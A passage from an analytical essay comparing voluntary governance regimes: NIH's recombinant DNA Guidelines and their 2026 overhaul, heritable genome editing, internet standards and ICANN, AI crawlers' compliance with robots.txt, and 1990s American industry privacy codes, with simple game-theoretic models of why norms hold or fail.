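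This is reasonable evidence that many companies accepted the rules, but not that they all did. Talbot doesn't say how many companies were doing such work, and a registered committee may still be lax. It is also hard to tell why companies took part. Fear of legislation probably helped in 1977, when many bills were pending, but it explains less about the registrations after 1980, when Congress had already failed to act. By then companies may have wanted NIH's approval because a firm that made insulin in large tanks of altered bacteria could tell its neighbours, and perhaps a court, that a federal committee had reviewed the process. NIH's control over university research may also have helped indirectly, because the companies recruited from laboratories where scientists already worked under the Guidelines.

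### Loosening the rules

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on *E. coli* K-12. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Some Asilomar participants had made similar arguments, but Fredrickson thought the conference had moved too fast to weigh them properly. The Falmouth conclusion removed the main reason for strict containment in the most common kind of experiment.

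NIH still took 18 months to change the rules. It published a first proposal in September 1977 and heard witnesses in December. In July 1978 it published a second proposal, with a document explaining why it had accepted some suggestions and rejected others. It mailed the second proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The revision of December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones entirely.

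The same revision set up a standing procedure for further changes:

1. Anyone could send NIH a proposed amendment.
2. NIH published it for comment at least 30 days before a meeting of the advisory committee.
3. The committee discussed it in public, heard anyone who wished to speak, and voted.
4. A senior NIH official made the final decision and published it.

Talbot lists 13 notices of changes to the Guidelines between April 1979 and August 1982. Most loosened the rules further by exempting more experiments, lowering containment levels or dropping requirements for prior approval. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks and updated its plan for this research after public comment. By 1983 researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated harm.

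Scientists bound by these rules could request changes but not make them, whereas AI companies today revise their own safety frameworks. NIH also began taking advice from a wider range of people. The original advisory committee had 14 members, all scientists. After 1978 it had 25, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and each university's biosafety committee needed two members from outside the institution. But the agency that funded the research still made the final decision, so it was hardly an independent regulator. Talbot was a senior NIH official when he wrote his account.

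Looser rules probably made compliance easier, since a biologist has less reason to evade P1 than P3. Good compliance in the 1980s is therefore weaker evidence of the rules' power than it would have been in 1976, just as compliance with whaling quotas was weak evidence when the quotas matched what the industry wanted to catch. The strict period is a better test of leverage, because scientists worked under the Asilomar restrictions, and then under tougher ones, for nearly four years while many thought the danger was exaggerated. Revision would not have helped much during those years if universities had been free to ignore the rules.

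Revision probably mattered more afterwards. At Asilomar the geneticist Joshua Lederberg worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, changing them after Falmouth would have required another law, and by then most biologists would have regarded the rules as pointless.

### The advisory committee and the 2026 overhaul

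As ordinary laboratory work came to seem less dangerous, the advisory committee that had written the Guidelines turned to gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. Its agenda in February 1990 included an experiment to insert a marker gene into people with cancer. The Food and Drug Administration also reviewed such trials, and NIH proposed abolishing the committee in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). After public comment, NIH kept the committee but removed its power to approve individual gene therapy trials in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997). In 2019 NIH ended its remaining special review of these trials, limited the Guidelines to biosafety, and renamed the committee, giving it a broader remit on emerging technologies.

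NIH now intends to replace the Guidelines too. Its director, Bhattacharya (2025), argued in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* that the Guidelines missed risks outside recombinant DNA and imposed more oversight than some low-risk work still needed. After six regional listening sessions and more than two hundred comments, NIH published a draft policy in August 2026 and took further comments until 19 October.

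The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would tighten some rules and loosen others. It would cover natural disease-causing organisms and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but would no longer cover modified plants. NIH's table of the changes (2026) shows that one member of a biosafety committee could approve certain low-risk experiments alone, which the current rules forbid. Local committees could lower containment for moderately dangerous organisms without asking NIH. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, whereas people can now get reports from NIH through freedom of information requests.

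NIH would still enforce the policy through funding. The policy would cover all relevant research at an institution that receives any NIH money, and NIH could end a grant if the institution broke the rules. Every biosafety committee would still need two outside members, as it has since 1978. NIH still has no such power over laboratories that receive none of its money, and it has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

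The government no longer relies on guidelines and local committees to oversee the most dangerous experiments. A separate federal policy prohibits some research that could make pathogens more harmful. FASEB's *Washington Update* describes a new independent board that will review high-risk work for all federal agencies.

### Heritable genome editing, where no funder had leverage

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos that will be used to start a pregnancy, so descendants may inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. They were asking scientists to hold back voluntarily, as Berg's committee had in 1974, but unlike the committee they did not get a funder to make the request a condition of its grants.

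In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese investigators reported that he had raised the money himself and avoided oversight, and a court sent him to prison the following year. NIH could not have stopped him by withholding a grant. It had announced in 2015 that it would not fund gene editing in human embryos, which kept public money out of the field but also gave NIH little influence over researchers in it.

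The statements may have had some effect despite the one breach, since very few scientists are known to have tried to produce such a pregnancy. The two cases also differ in ways unrelated to funding. The 1974 pause lasted months and ended with permission to proceed, while the 2015 statement had no end date. A single birth was also enough to break the norm publicly, whereas carelessness in a P3 laboratory might have gone unnoticed.

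Revision would also be harder in this field. The Falmouth experts could largely settle from evidence whether K-12 was dangerous, but governments can't settle by experiment whether parents should be allowed to alter their descendants. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines and withdrew it in 2025, after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a wider consultation began in October 2026. The council could revise its text easily, but it still had to find out what people would accept.

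Meanwhile the technique has improved. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports experiments on human embryos with base editing, which often works better than earlier methods. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that a New York company, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company faces a legal barrier, as the headline indicates, as well as professional disapproval. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for enforceable international rules, as *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports.

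### Did scientists' self-government cost them public trust?

In a 2025 essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the historian Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the Asilomar conference's legacy is a model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. People still treat the conference as an example to follow, and AI researchers met at the same centre to write the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Hurlbut thinks its admirers have drawn the wrong lesson. He accepts that self-government may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' freedom for a while, but says it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

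In 1975, the scientists' group Science for the People told participants at Asilomar in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate recombinant DNA technology wisely on their own. The group called for the research pause to continue until the public had more say. The conference never formally discussed the letter, and years of angry hearings, town meetings and lawsuits followed. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that an expert meeting was appropriate when so few people could do the work, but that he no longer thinks researchers alone should decide how science moves forward.

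Defenders reply that expert rules allowed a valuable science to grow safely. Smyth and Pavlovich (2025), in *Innovation and biotechnology*, write that the Asilomar guidelines rested on the best science available and became the basis of regulation in many countries. They say trouble began around 2000, when activists pushed governments into needless restrictions on genetically modified crops and other products. But Hurlbut could cite this same opposition as the distrust he describes. The timing doesn't show which side is right, because public attitudes had about 25 years to change for other reasons.

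The Cambridge citizens' board is a more direct test of public participation. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research, essentially under the NIH rules. This supports the defenders' view that the rules were reasonable, but also suggests scientists had less to fear from outsiders than many of them thought at Asilomar.

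## Internet norms that benefit those who follow them

Internet providers follow the network's technical standards, some of which are more than forty years old, even though they rarely face fines for ignoring them. Nobody pays them to comply either, whereas NIH paid biologists who followed its Guidelines. The usual explanation is that the standards are self-enforcing, meaning that providers benefit from following them. This explanation fits the protocols that carry data between networks better than it fits robots.txt, a 1994 convention by which websites ask automated programs to stay away from some pages. Search engines generally followed robots.txt for decades, but several AI companies now make exceptions to it or ignore it.

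### Coordination and temptation

Game theory distinguishes two situations in which people may follow a rule without a regulator. The first is a coordination game. Suppose two networks each choose between a shared protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data) and a rival one. Each cell of the payoff table lists the first network's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second uses shared protocol | Second uses rival protocol |
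|---|---|---|
| First uses shared protocol | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| First uses rival protocol | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second network uses the shared protocol, the first gets 3 by using it too and 1 by using a rival protocol. Nobody has to punish a network that deviates, because it loses its connection to the other. A poor standard can last for the same reason. Even if the rival protocol gave each network 4 when both used it, a network that switched alone would drop from 3 to 1.

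In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by breaking the rule while the other keeps it.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A party that defects against a cooperator gets 5 points, which game theorists call T, for temptation. Mutual cooperation gives each party R, the reward of 3, and mutual defection gives each P, the punishment of 1. In a single round, a party scores more by defecting, whatever the other party does.

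Repetition can change this. Suppose each party cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, so it is close to 1 for a patient party and close to 0 for one that cares only about the present. Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

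δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting is worth 9. At 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so participants stop following the rule.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75. Slow detection also raises it. In the original game, a party that can defect for two rounds before anyone notices needs a discount factor of about 0.71 to keep cooperating. A change in payoffs or detection speed can therefore cause a norm of this kind to fail even if its wording stays the same.

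### Rough consensus and running code

The internet's standards appear in a numbered series of documents called Requests for Comments, or RFCs. Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, wrote the first in April 1969 for the ARPANET, the American military research network from which the internet grew. He chose the modest name because he and his fellow students had no authority to tell anyone how to build the network. Since 1986, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been the main body developing these standards. It has no formal membership, and anyone can take part.

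A proposal usually becomes a standard in these steps:

1. Someone posts a draft, which expires after six months unless its authors update it.
2. A working group discusses it at meetings and on a public mailing list.
3. The group's chairs judge whether it has "rough consensus". They don't count votes. The group must deal with each technical objection, but it need not satisfy everyone who objects.
4. After a wider call for comments, a steering group approves the text and an editor publishes it as an RFC. Nobody can alter an RFC after that, so a revision gets a new number.

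"Running code" is the other half of the IETF's motto, which comes from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist David Clark. A specification reaches the highest grade, Internet Standard, only when at least two independent teams have built it, their versions work together, and people use it widely.

Companies don't have to follow the result. But if an internet provider arranged the addresses on its data packets differently from everyone else, other networks' equipment could not read the addresses and would discard the packets. The provider's customers could reach only each other, and they would soon leave. This is the coordination game, with billions of other users in place of the second network.

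The process also selects for rules that people want to follow. The IETF and its predecessors have published more than 9,000 RFCs, and many describe protocols that hardly anyone uses. The long life of the successful protocols is therefore weak evidence that the process makes rules last.

TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries most internet traffic, gained its first users partly through compulsion. The US Defense Department paid for the ARPANET and ordered its users to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, after which computers that had not converted generally lost their connection. TCP/IP then stayed in use because anyone who abandoned it would lose contact with the rest of the network.

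Governments had less leverage once many networks had settled on TCP/IP. In the 1980s governments in Europe and North America backed a rival family of protocols called OSI. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment, but it dropped the requirement in 1995. OSI struggled partly because its products were late and complicated, and partly because buyers who chose them found few others to connect to.

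One comparison within the IETF's own work suggests that payoffs matter more than process. In 2000, it published advice that networks should discard outgoing packets with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's computers. Filtering takes work for a network but mostly protects others. A quarter of a century later, researchers still find networks that do not filter, even though the IETF produced this advice through the same open process as standards that almost everyone follows.

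The slow spread of IPv6 illustrates the lock-in problem. The IETF first published this new addressing system in 1995 because the old one would run out of addresses, but three decades later only about half of Google's users connect through it. A network that adopts IPv6 must also keep paying to support the old system in order to reach everyone else.

### Domain names, where control of a list gives leverage

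The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020) describes how a handful of university computer scientists first managed it through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). In the late 1990s the US Commerce Department arranged for a new Californian non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to take over under a contract the department supervised.

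ICANN has leverage that the IETF lacks because it maintains the root, the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .org, and the organisations that run them. A company needs ICANN's accreditation to sell .com names, and the accreditation contract requires it to bind its customers to ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes. A company that refuses can lose the right to sell them. ICANN has much weaker contracts, or none, with the operators of national domains such as .de.

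Control of the root, the master list of top-level domains, is valuable only because almost everyone uses the same one. Anyone can set up a rival root, and several groups have, but most internet users can't reach a name listed only there. In January 1998 Jon Postel, who ran IANA, asked the operators of eight of the servers that distribute the list to copy it from his computer instead of from the government's contractor. They did, though he had no legal power over them, and he reversed the change only after officials objected. The root's authority therefore depended partly on the operators' willingness to follow Postel.

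The US government said in 1998 that its role should end as soon as was practical, and its contract with ICANN later expired on 30 September 2016, after two years of international negotiation. Thierer quotes two former officials who call this the "most successful demonstration" of governance by companies, engineers, governments and civil society together. Both officials had helped to run the handover, and Thierer works at a research centre that favours light regulation. Still, the network did not split into rival roots when American supervision ended, so supervision was probably not what held it together. However, ICANN's own contracts remained in force, so the handover does not show what would happen without them.

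Some governments would prefer an intergovernmental body to have more say over the internet. The UN General Assembly considered the question again in December 2025, twenty years after the World Summit on the Information Society, and reaffirmed that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should all take part in governing the internet. It also made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting whose mandate had needed periodic renewal. The Forum discusses policy but cannot make binding decisions, so the IETF remained responsible for its protocols and ICANN for the root.

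### Why search engines followed robots.txt

A robots.txt file sits at the top level of a website. A crawler, the kind of program that search engines use to copy web pages, should read it before opening anything else. Each group of rules begins with a line that names a crawler, such as `User-agent: Googlebot`, followed by lines such as `Disallow: /private/`, a request not to open any page in that folder. An asterisk in place of the name applies the rules to every crawler that has no group of its own. The file doesn't block access, so a crawler that never reads it can open the same pages as any other visitor.

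Martijn Koster, a software engineer in Britain, proposed the robots.txt convention in 1994 after a crawler overloaded his server. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) explains that website owners at the time needed a way to tell cooperative crawlers from disruptive ones. Koster warned in his original description that nobody enforced the convention.

Search engines had good reasons to follow the convention. According to *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024), it limits excessive traffic to websites and makes crawlers more efficient, and all the major search engines generally respect it. The pages that early site owners disallowed were often duplicates, login forms or endlessly generated calendars, which were of little use to search engines. Site owners wanted search engines to copy their other pages because searchers would then visit them.

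In the terms of the second table, the temptation to defect was small, and search engines and websites expected to deal with each other for years. A search engine had to revisit a site regularly to keep its index current, and the site could block a crawler that misbehaved. For many pages, the situation may even have been closer to a coordination game, since a crawler that ignored robots.txt mostly wasted its own time. By contrast, websites got nothing in return for honoring Do Not Track, a browser signal that let users ask not to be tracked across the web.

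The IETF did not publish robots.txt as a formal standard until September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Koster wrote the standard, RFC 9309, with three engineers from Google. Compliance remained voluntary. The standard mostly recorded existing practice and settled details such as which rule applies when two overlap and what a crawler should do if it cannot reach the file.

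### What AI companies changed

AI companies use crawlers to collect training data, the text and images from which a model learns. A search engine that copies a news article may send readers to it, but a company that trains a model on the article need not send anyone. Chatbots that look up web pages provide some links. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) found that AI applications supplied 0.102 percent of the visitors who came from elsewhere to the sites TollBit monitors in the second quarter of 2025. Google sent 831 people for each one who came from an AI application. For every 100 visits by its crawler, Google sent 454 human visitors in the second quarter of 2024 and 312 a year later. TollBit sells a service that charges AI companies for access to websites, so it benefits when these figures alarm site owners.

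Site owners began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Research cited in *terms.txt* (2026) examined large collections of training text and found almost no such restrictions in April 2023. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5 percent of the text and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* by Cui, Zha and colleagues found that about 7 percent of 582,281 robots.txt files named at least one crawler connected with language models.

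These new rules protect a site's most valuable pages, whereas the old ones mostly covered pages that search engines did not want. Companies therefore have more to gain by ignoring the new rules, so they must give more weight to future benefits for cooperation to hold. Future access may also matter less to them, because a company can train on a copied article many times without requesting it again. But it will still want next year's articles, so the threat of losing access has some force.

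Many website owners never use robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) surveyed 203 artists, and 59 percent had not heard of robots.txt. Among 293 artists whose websites used Squarespace, which has a single button for refusing AI crawlers, only 17 percent had turned it on. Other publishers negotiated licensing deals instead. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's training crawler, many of them owned by publishers that had announced deals with the company.

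### Which AI crawlers comply

Compliance depends heavily on a crawler's purpose. In the same study, the researchers ran two websites from September 2024 to March 2025 with robots.txt files that disallowed AI crawlers. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

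The researchers also tested page fetchers, which open a page because someone has asked a chatbot a question. ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers obeyed robots.txt when the researchers triggered them in November 2024. Of 23 fetchers that other companies ran for apps inside ChatGPT, only one read the file and complied, and twenty never opened it. The test covered only two websites, but the researchers controlled both and could see every request. Cui and colleagues also ran a test server, but there ChatGPT's own fetcher, ChatGPT-User, opened pages that robots.txt disallowed.

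PPC Land (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt. OpenAI now justifies this in its documentation on the grounds that a person, not the company, starts each request. Google said much the same about its own fetchers in March 2026, and Perplexity takes this position too. Anthropic says that all three of its crawlers, including its fetcher, follow robots.txt.

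The most recent figures, from TollBit, cover the first half of 2026. About 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on the European sites it discusses, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, regardless of what the operator has promised. A fetcher that few sites have named can also look compliant because it has few rules to break.

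Earlier TollBit data suggest declining compliance, with the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rising from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Those figures cover requests worldwide, while the 2026 figure covers fetchers on European sites, so together they do not show a trend. Both sets of figures may be too low, because some AI agents now use ordinary browsers and look like human visitors in a site's records. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was fetching pages under undeclared identities from sites that had refused its named crawler. Such disguises delay detection, which makes defection more attractive in the repeated game.

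A page can still end up in a company's models even if the company's own crawler follows the site's rules. Many AI companies train on data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web with a separate crawler. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site set conflicting rules for an AI company's crawler and Common Crawl's.

The simple repeated game does not predict this pattern. A page fetcher returns whenever users ask about a site, so its operator has more future access to lose than a company collecting training data, yet fetchers comply less. One reason may be that users notice at once when a chatbot cannot open a page. Another is probably that publishers have sued AI companies over training, and a company that ignored robots.txt while collecting the data would look worse in court. Copyright law may therefore explain training crawlers' compliance as much as fear of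 retaliation does. Their compliance also matters less than it used to. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by about 15 percent between the second and last quarters of 2025, while visits by bots that fetch pages for answers rose by about a third.

Robots.txt worked for almost thirty years because crawler and website operators had compatible interests. The 2022 standard kept the old rules nearly intact, and search engines still generally follow them. Compliance weakened where those interests changed, so a norm's long record doesn't reliably predict whether newcomers will follow it when they have more to gain by breaking it.

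### Retaliation by blocking

A website can punish a crawler by refusing its requests. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* estimates that about 14 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. But punishment can also hurt the site. Google used the same crawler for search and for AI, so a site that blocked it would disappear from search results. Researchers at Rutgers and the Wharton School found that news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt. A publisher's threat to block a crawler permanently is not very credible if blocking it would drive away readers.

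An intermediary can make the threat stronger. More than a fifth of web domains use Cloudflare, which filters traffic before it reaches them. For domains new to its service, Cloudflare has blocked training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertisements since 15 September 2026. Customers who block training now also block crawlers that combine search with training, such as Google's, unless they opt out. An AI company that abuses Cloudflare's signals can lose its trusted status across all sites that use Cloudflare. This gives Cloudflare leverage much like ICANN's. It no longer relies on crawler operators choosing to comply, though it must still recognise their crawlers.

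### What courts have made of the file

American courts have given robots.txt some weight but have not made it binding. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that an author had implicitly allowed Google to show stored copies of his pages, partly because he knew the standard ways to refuse and had not used them. The publisher Ziff Davis later argued that OpenAI had bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt, which would violate American copyright law. A federal judge in New York rejected this claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. The ruling did not decide whether copying Ziff Davis's articles infringed copyright.

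European law gives robots.txt more force. Under a 2019 copyright directive, companies may generally copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online works should reserve it in a machine-readable form, and a robots.txt file can qualify. In 2024, however, an Amsterdam court found a Dutch publisher's file insufficient against a news-monitoring company because the file named only particular AI crawlers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to follow robots.txt. The 1994 convention is thus starting to become law in Europe, though not in the United States.

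### The unfinished successor

Robots.txt was designed to control which crawler may open which page. A site owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data also needs a way to limit how the page is used afterwards. The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in early 2025 to provide one. Its drafts define categories of use that a site can allow or disallow separately. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defined the categories as AI training and search, so an owner could write `train-ai=n, search=y`.

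The group has struggled to agree. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records that the group moved the deadline for its specifications from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contested terms from the draft, and the chair told an IETF meeting that it made little progress between its special sessions. The August draft carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus, and the group has revised it since. Rough consensus comes more easily when everyone needs a common answer in order to connect, but publishers and AI companies want different answers, and an AI company can keep crawling without a common one.

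In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they planned to support a simpler signal (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the proposal by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, would let a site name a purpose instead of a crawler in an ordinary robots.txt group. One group could then refuse training by several companies at once. The proposal is an individual's draft, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard.

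The companies will apply the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google it will also cover "grounding", the use of live web pages to support a chatbot's answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will lose that protection unless they switch.

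The new signal makes a refusal easier to express, but training on a refused page remains just as valuable. Keller and Thomson write in the IETF draft that whoever receives a preference has "a choice whether to follow" it. Outside pressure may encourage compliance. Google has said that its plan responds to requests from publishers and regulators and fits the EU's code of practice, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ*. Joint action may also help, since a company that honoured refusals alone would have less data than its competitors, but neither ByteDance nor Perplexity was among the four companies that made the announcement.

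## Privacy codes adopted to avoid legislation

An industry that writes a code only to avoid a stricter law will probably abandon it once the threat of that law passes. This seems to have happened with most of the privacy programmes that American companies started in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress took an interest in online privacy. The video game rating system also began under a threat of legislation, in 1994, but publishers still use it even though the threat has largely gone.

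### What a legislative threat is worth to a firm

Economists developed this explanation to study pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a firm that can agree to cut pollution voluntarily or wait to see whether the legislature passes a law. The firm accepts the agreement if

voluntary cost ≤ probability of the law × cost of the law

If a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing, the firm will spend up to 60 to avoid it. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the firm will spend at most 10. A regulator in a weak bargaining position may settle for less than these amounts. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) concludes that a bigger threat generally leads to a bigger cut in pollution.

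When the threat of legislation weakens, firms' voluntary cuts shrink less than their spending does, because firms take the cheapest measures first. For example, suppose the cost of a cut is its square, so a law requiring a cut of 10 units would cost firms 100. A 60 percent chance of that law justifies spending 60, which pays for a cut of about 7.7 units. A 10 percent chance justifies spending 10, which pays for about 3.2. Posting a privacy policy is cheap compared with giving up valuable data, so a weak threat may be enough to keep the policies online.

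Segerson and Miceli take the probability of a law as given, but Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the firm influence it. In their model, a firm that cleans up a little on its own leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one passed. A modest code can therefore save a firm money by making a law less likely. Suppose the firm in the first example spends 10 upfront and this lowers the chance of the law from 60 to 20 percent. Its expected cost falls from 60 to 28 (a 20 percent chance of paying 100 and an 80 percent chance of paying 10).

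Firms may also sign an agreement that they do not intend to keep. Few voluntary agreements are legally binding, so a regulator can usually punish a breach only by going back to the legislature, which takes time. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) shows that a firm that cares little about future costs may sign just to delay the law. For example, if a firm counts next period's costs at half their value, and fighting and obeying the law would cost it 100 in total, it will break any agreement that costs more than 50 to keep.

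In an industry with many firms, each firm is also tempted to free-ride, because when a law fails to pass, every firm escapes it, including those that spent nothing on the voluntary effort. Segerson and Miceli find that this temptation can make an agreement less likely.

These models describe a single round of bargaining, not how a code fares over decades. But if firms reconsider the bargain every year, they should cut their spending when the threat of legislation recedes, while keeping what they have already paid for. A factory that has installed a chimney filter, for example, has little reason to remove it. A privacy programme needs new money every year for staff, audits and complaints, so it should decline faster.

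Environmental research gives the idea some support. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020), a review of many studies, concludes that mandatory rules typically improve firms' environmental performance, while voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to do much. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary schemes work best under a strong threat of regulation.

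### Five American privacy programmes

Gellman and Dixon describe five programmes that industry ran itself between 1997 and 2007.

| Programme | Dates | Promise | Members | Enforcement | End or later form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997–2001 | Restrict the use and sale of non-public information that identifies or locates people | 14 companies, including Equifax and Lexis-Nexis | Yearly reviews, but no reports on its website | Closed in September 2001 |
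| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000–2002 | Educate consumers and develop model practices for businesses | Large companies such as IBM, Ford and AT&T | None on record | Passed its website to BBBOnline |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998–about 2001 | Promote self-regulation and the posting of privacy policies | More than 60 companies and associations in 1998, about 30 in 2011 | Guidelines on enforcement, but no checks on record | Inactive and closed to new members |
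| Network Advertising Initiative (first version) | 1999–2007 | Let people opt out of targeted advertising | 12 companies at first, 2 in 2002 | Complaints went to TRUSTe, a privacy-seal organisation; no evidence of the required audits | New principles in 2008 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program | 1998–2007 | Award a seal to sites that post a privacy policy and follow it | 244 companies in 2000 | Independent verification and a complaints service that published statistics | Stopped taking applications in 2007, then disappeared |

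Most of these dates fit the hypothesis that companies adopted privacy codes to avoid legislation. The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, just after the FTC had recommended that Congress pass an online privacy law, and the next year it announced a campaign costing $30 million to $40 million. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such a law. By the middle of 2002 the Privacy Leadership Initiative was handing over its work, the Online Privacy Alliance had gone quiet, and the Network Advertising Initiative had only two members left.

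At least one of the codes also seems to have weakened the threat of legislation, as in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. The FTC advised Congress to give the Individual Reference Services Group a chance to show that its principles worked, even though the principles gave people no way to see the public records that the companies held about them. The FTC thought this gap might be significant.

It is harder to tell why that group closed. It said it was closing because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, now regulated the information its members sold. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive because the Act applies to financial institutions, not to companies that locate people. That is probably too strong, since rules under the Act did limit the resale of personal details from credit bureaus' files, an important source for these companies. The group had challenged the rules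 in court and lost a few months before it closed. But the Act had been law for almost two years when the group closed, and Gellman and Dixon cite reports from the time that the members no longer felt threatened and did not want to keep paying.

The dot-com crash is another possible explanation, since many internet advertising companies failed or merged in 2000 and 2001. The later history of the Network Advertising Initiative helps separate the two explanations. Online advertising recovered strongly after 2003, but the initiative attracted new members mainly by creating an associate category whose members did not have to follow all its rules. In 2007, when the FTC scheduled a public meeting on targeted advertising, several companies joined or said they would. The following year, the initiative asked for public comment on a draft of new principles, which it had never done with the old ones.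 Its membership therefore followed the FTC's attention more closely than it followed the market.

By October 2011 the initiative had 74 members, and it had joined other trade groups to form the Digital Advertising Alliance, which had its own code. Researchers who checked the members' websites twice that year found that most followed the new rules only in part, though compliance was higher in the summer than in the spring.

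The old opt-out recorded a person's refusal in a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. So people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted their refusal.

BBBOnline fits the hypothesis less well. It had the strictest requirements of the five, so its members should have been the first to leave when the threat of legislation receded, but it lasted about five years longer than the Privacy Leadership Initiative. Some members may have valued the seal because it reassured customers. That benefit was evidently small, since only 244 companies had joined by 2000. Gellman and Dixon suspect that the demanding rules put others off.

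The US Commerce Department and the European Commission agreed on the Safe Harbor Framework in 2000. It let an American company receive personal data from Europe, despite the EU's limits on such transfers, if the company certified each year that it followed seven privacy principles. This gave companies a continuing reason to sign up that did not depend on Congress, and the scheme outlasted most of the others. But three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many participants did not meet the requirements, and the Commerce Department responded mainly by adding a disclaimer to its website. The European Union's highest court struck down the framework in 2015, chiefly because of American government surveillance.

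### P3P and the browser that accepted nonsense

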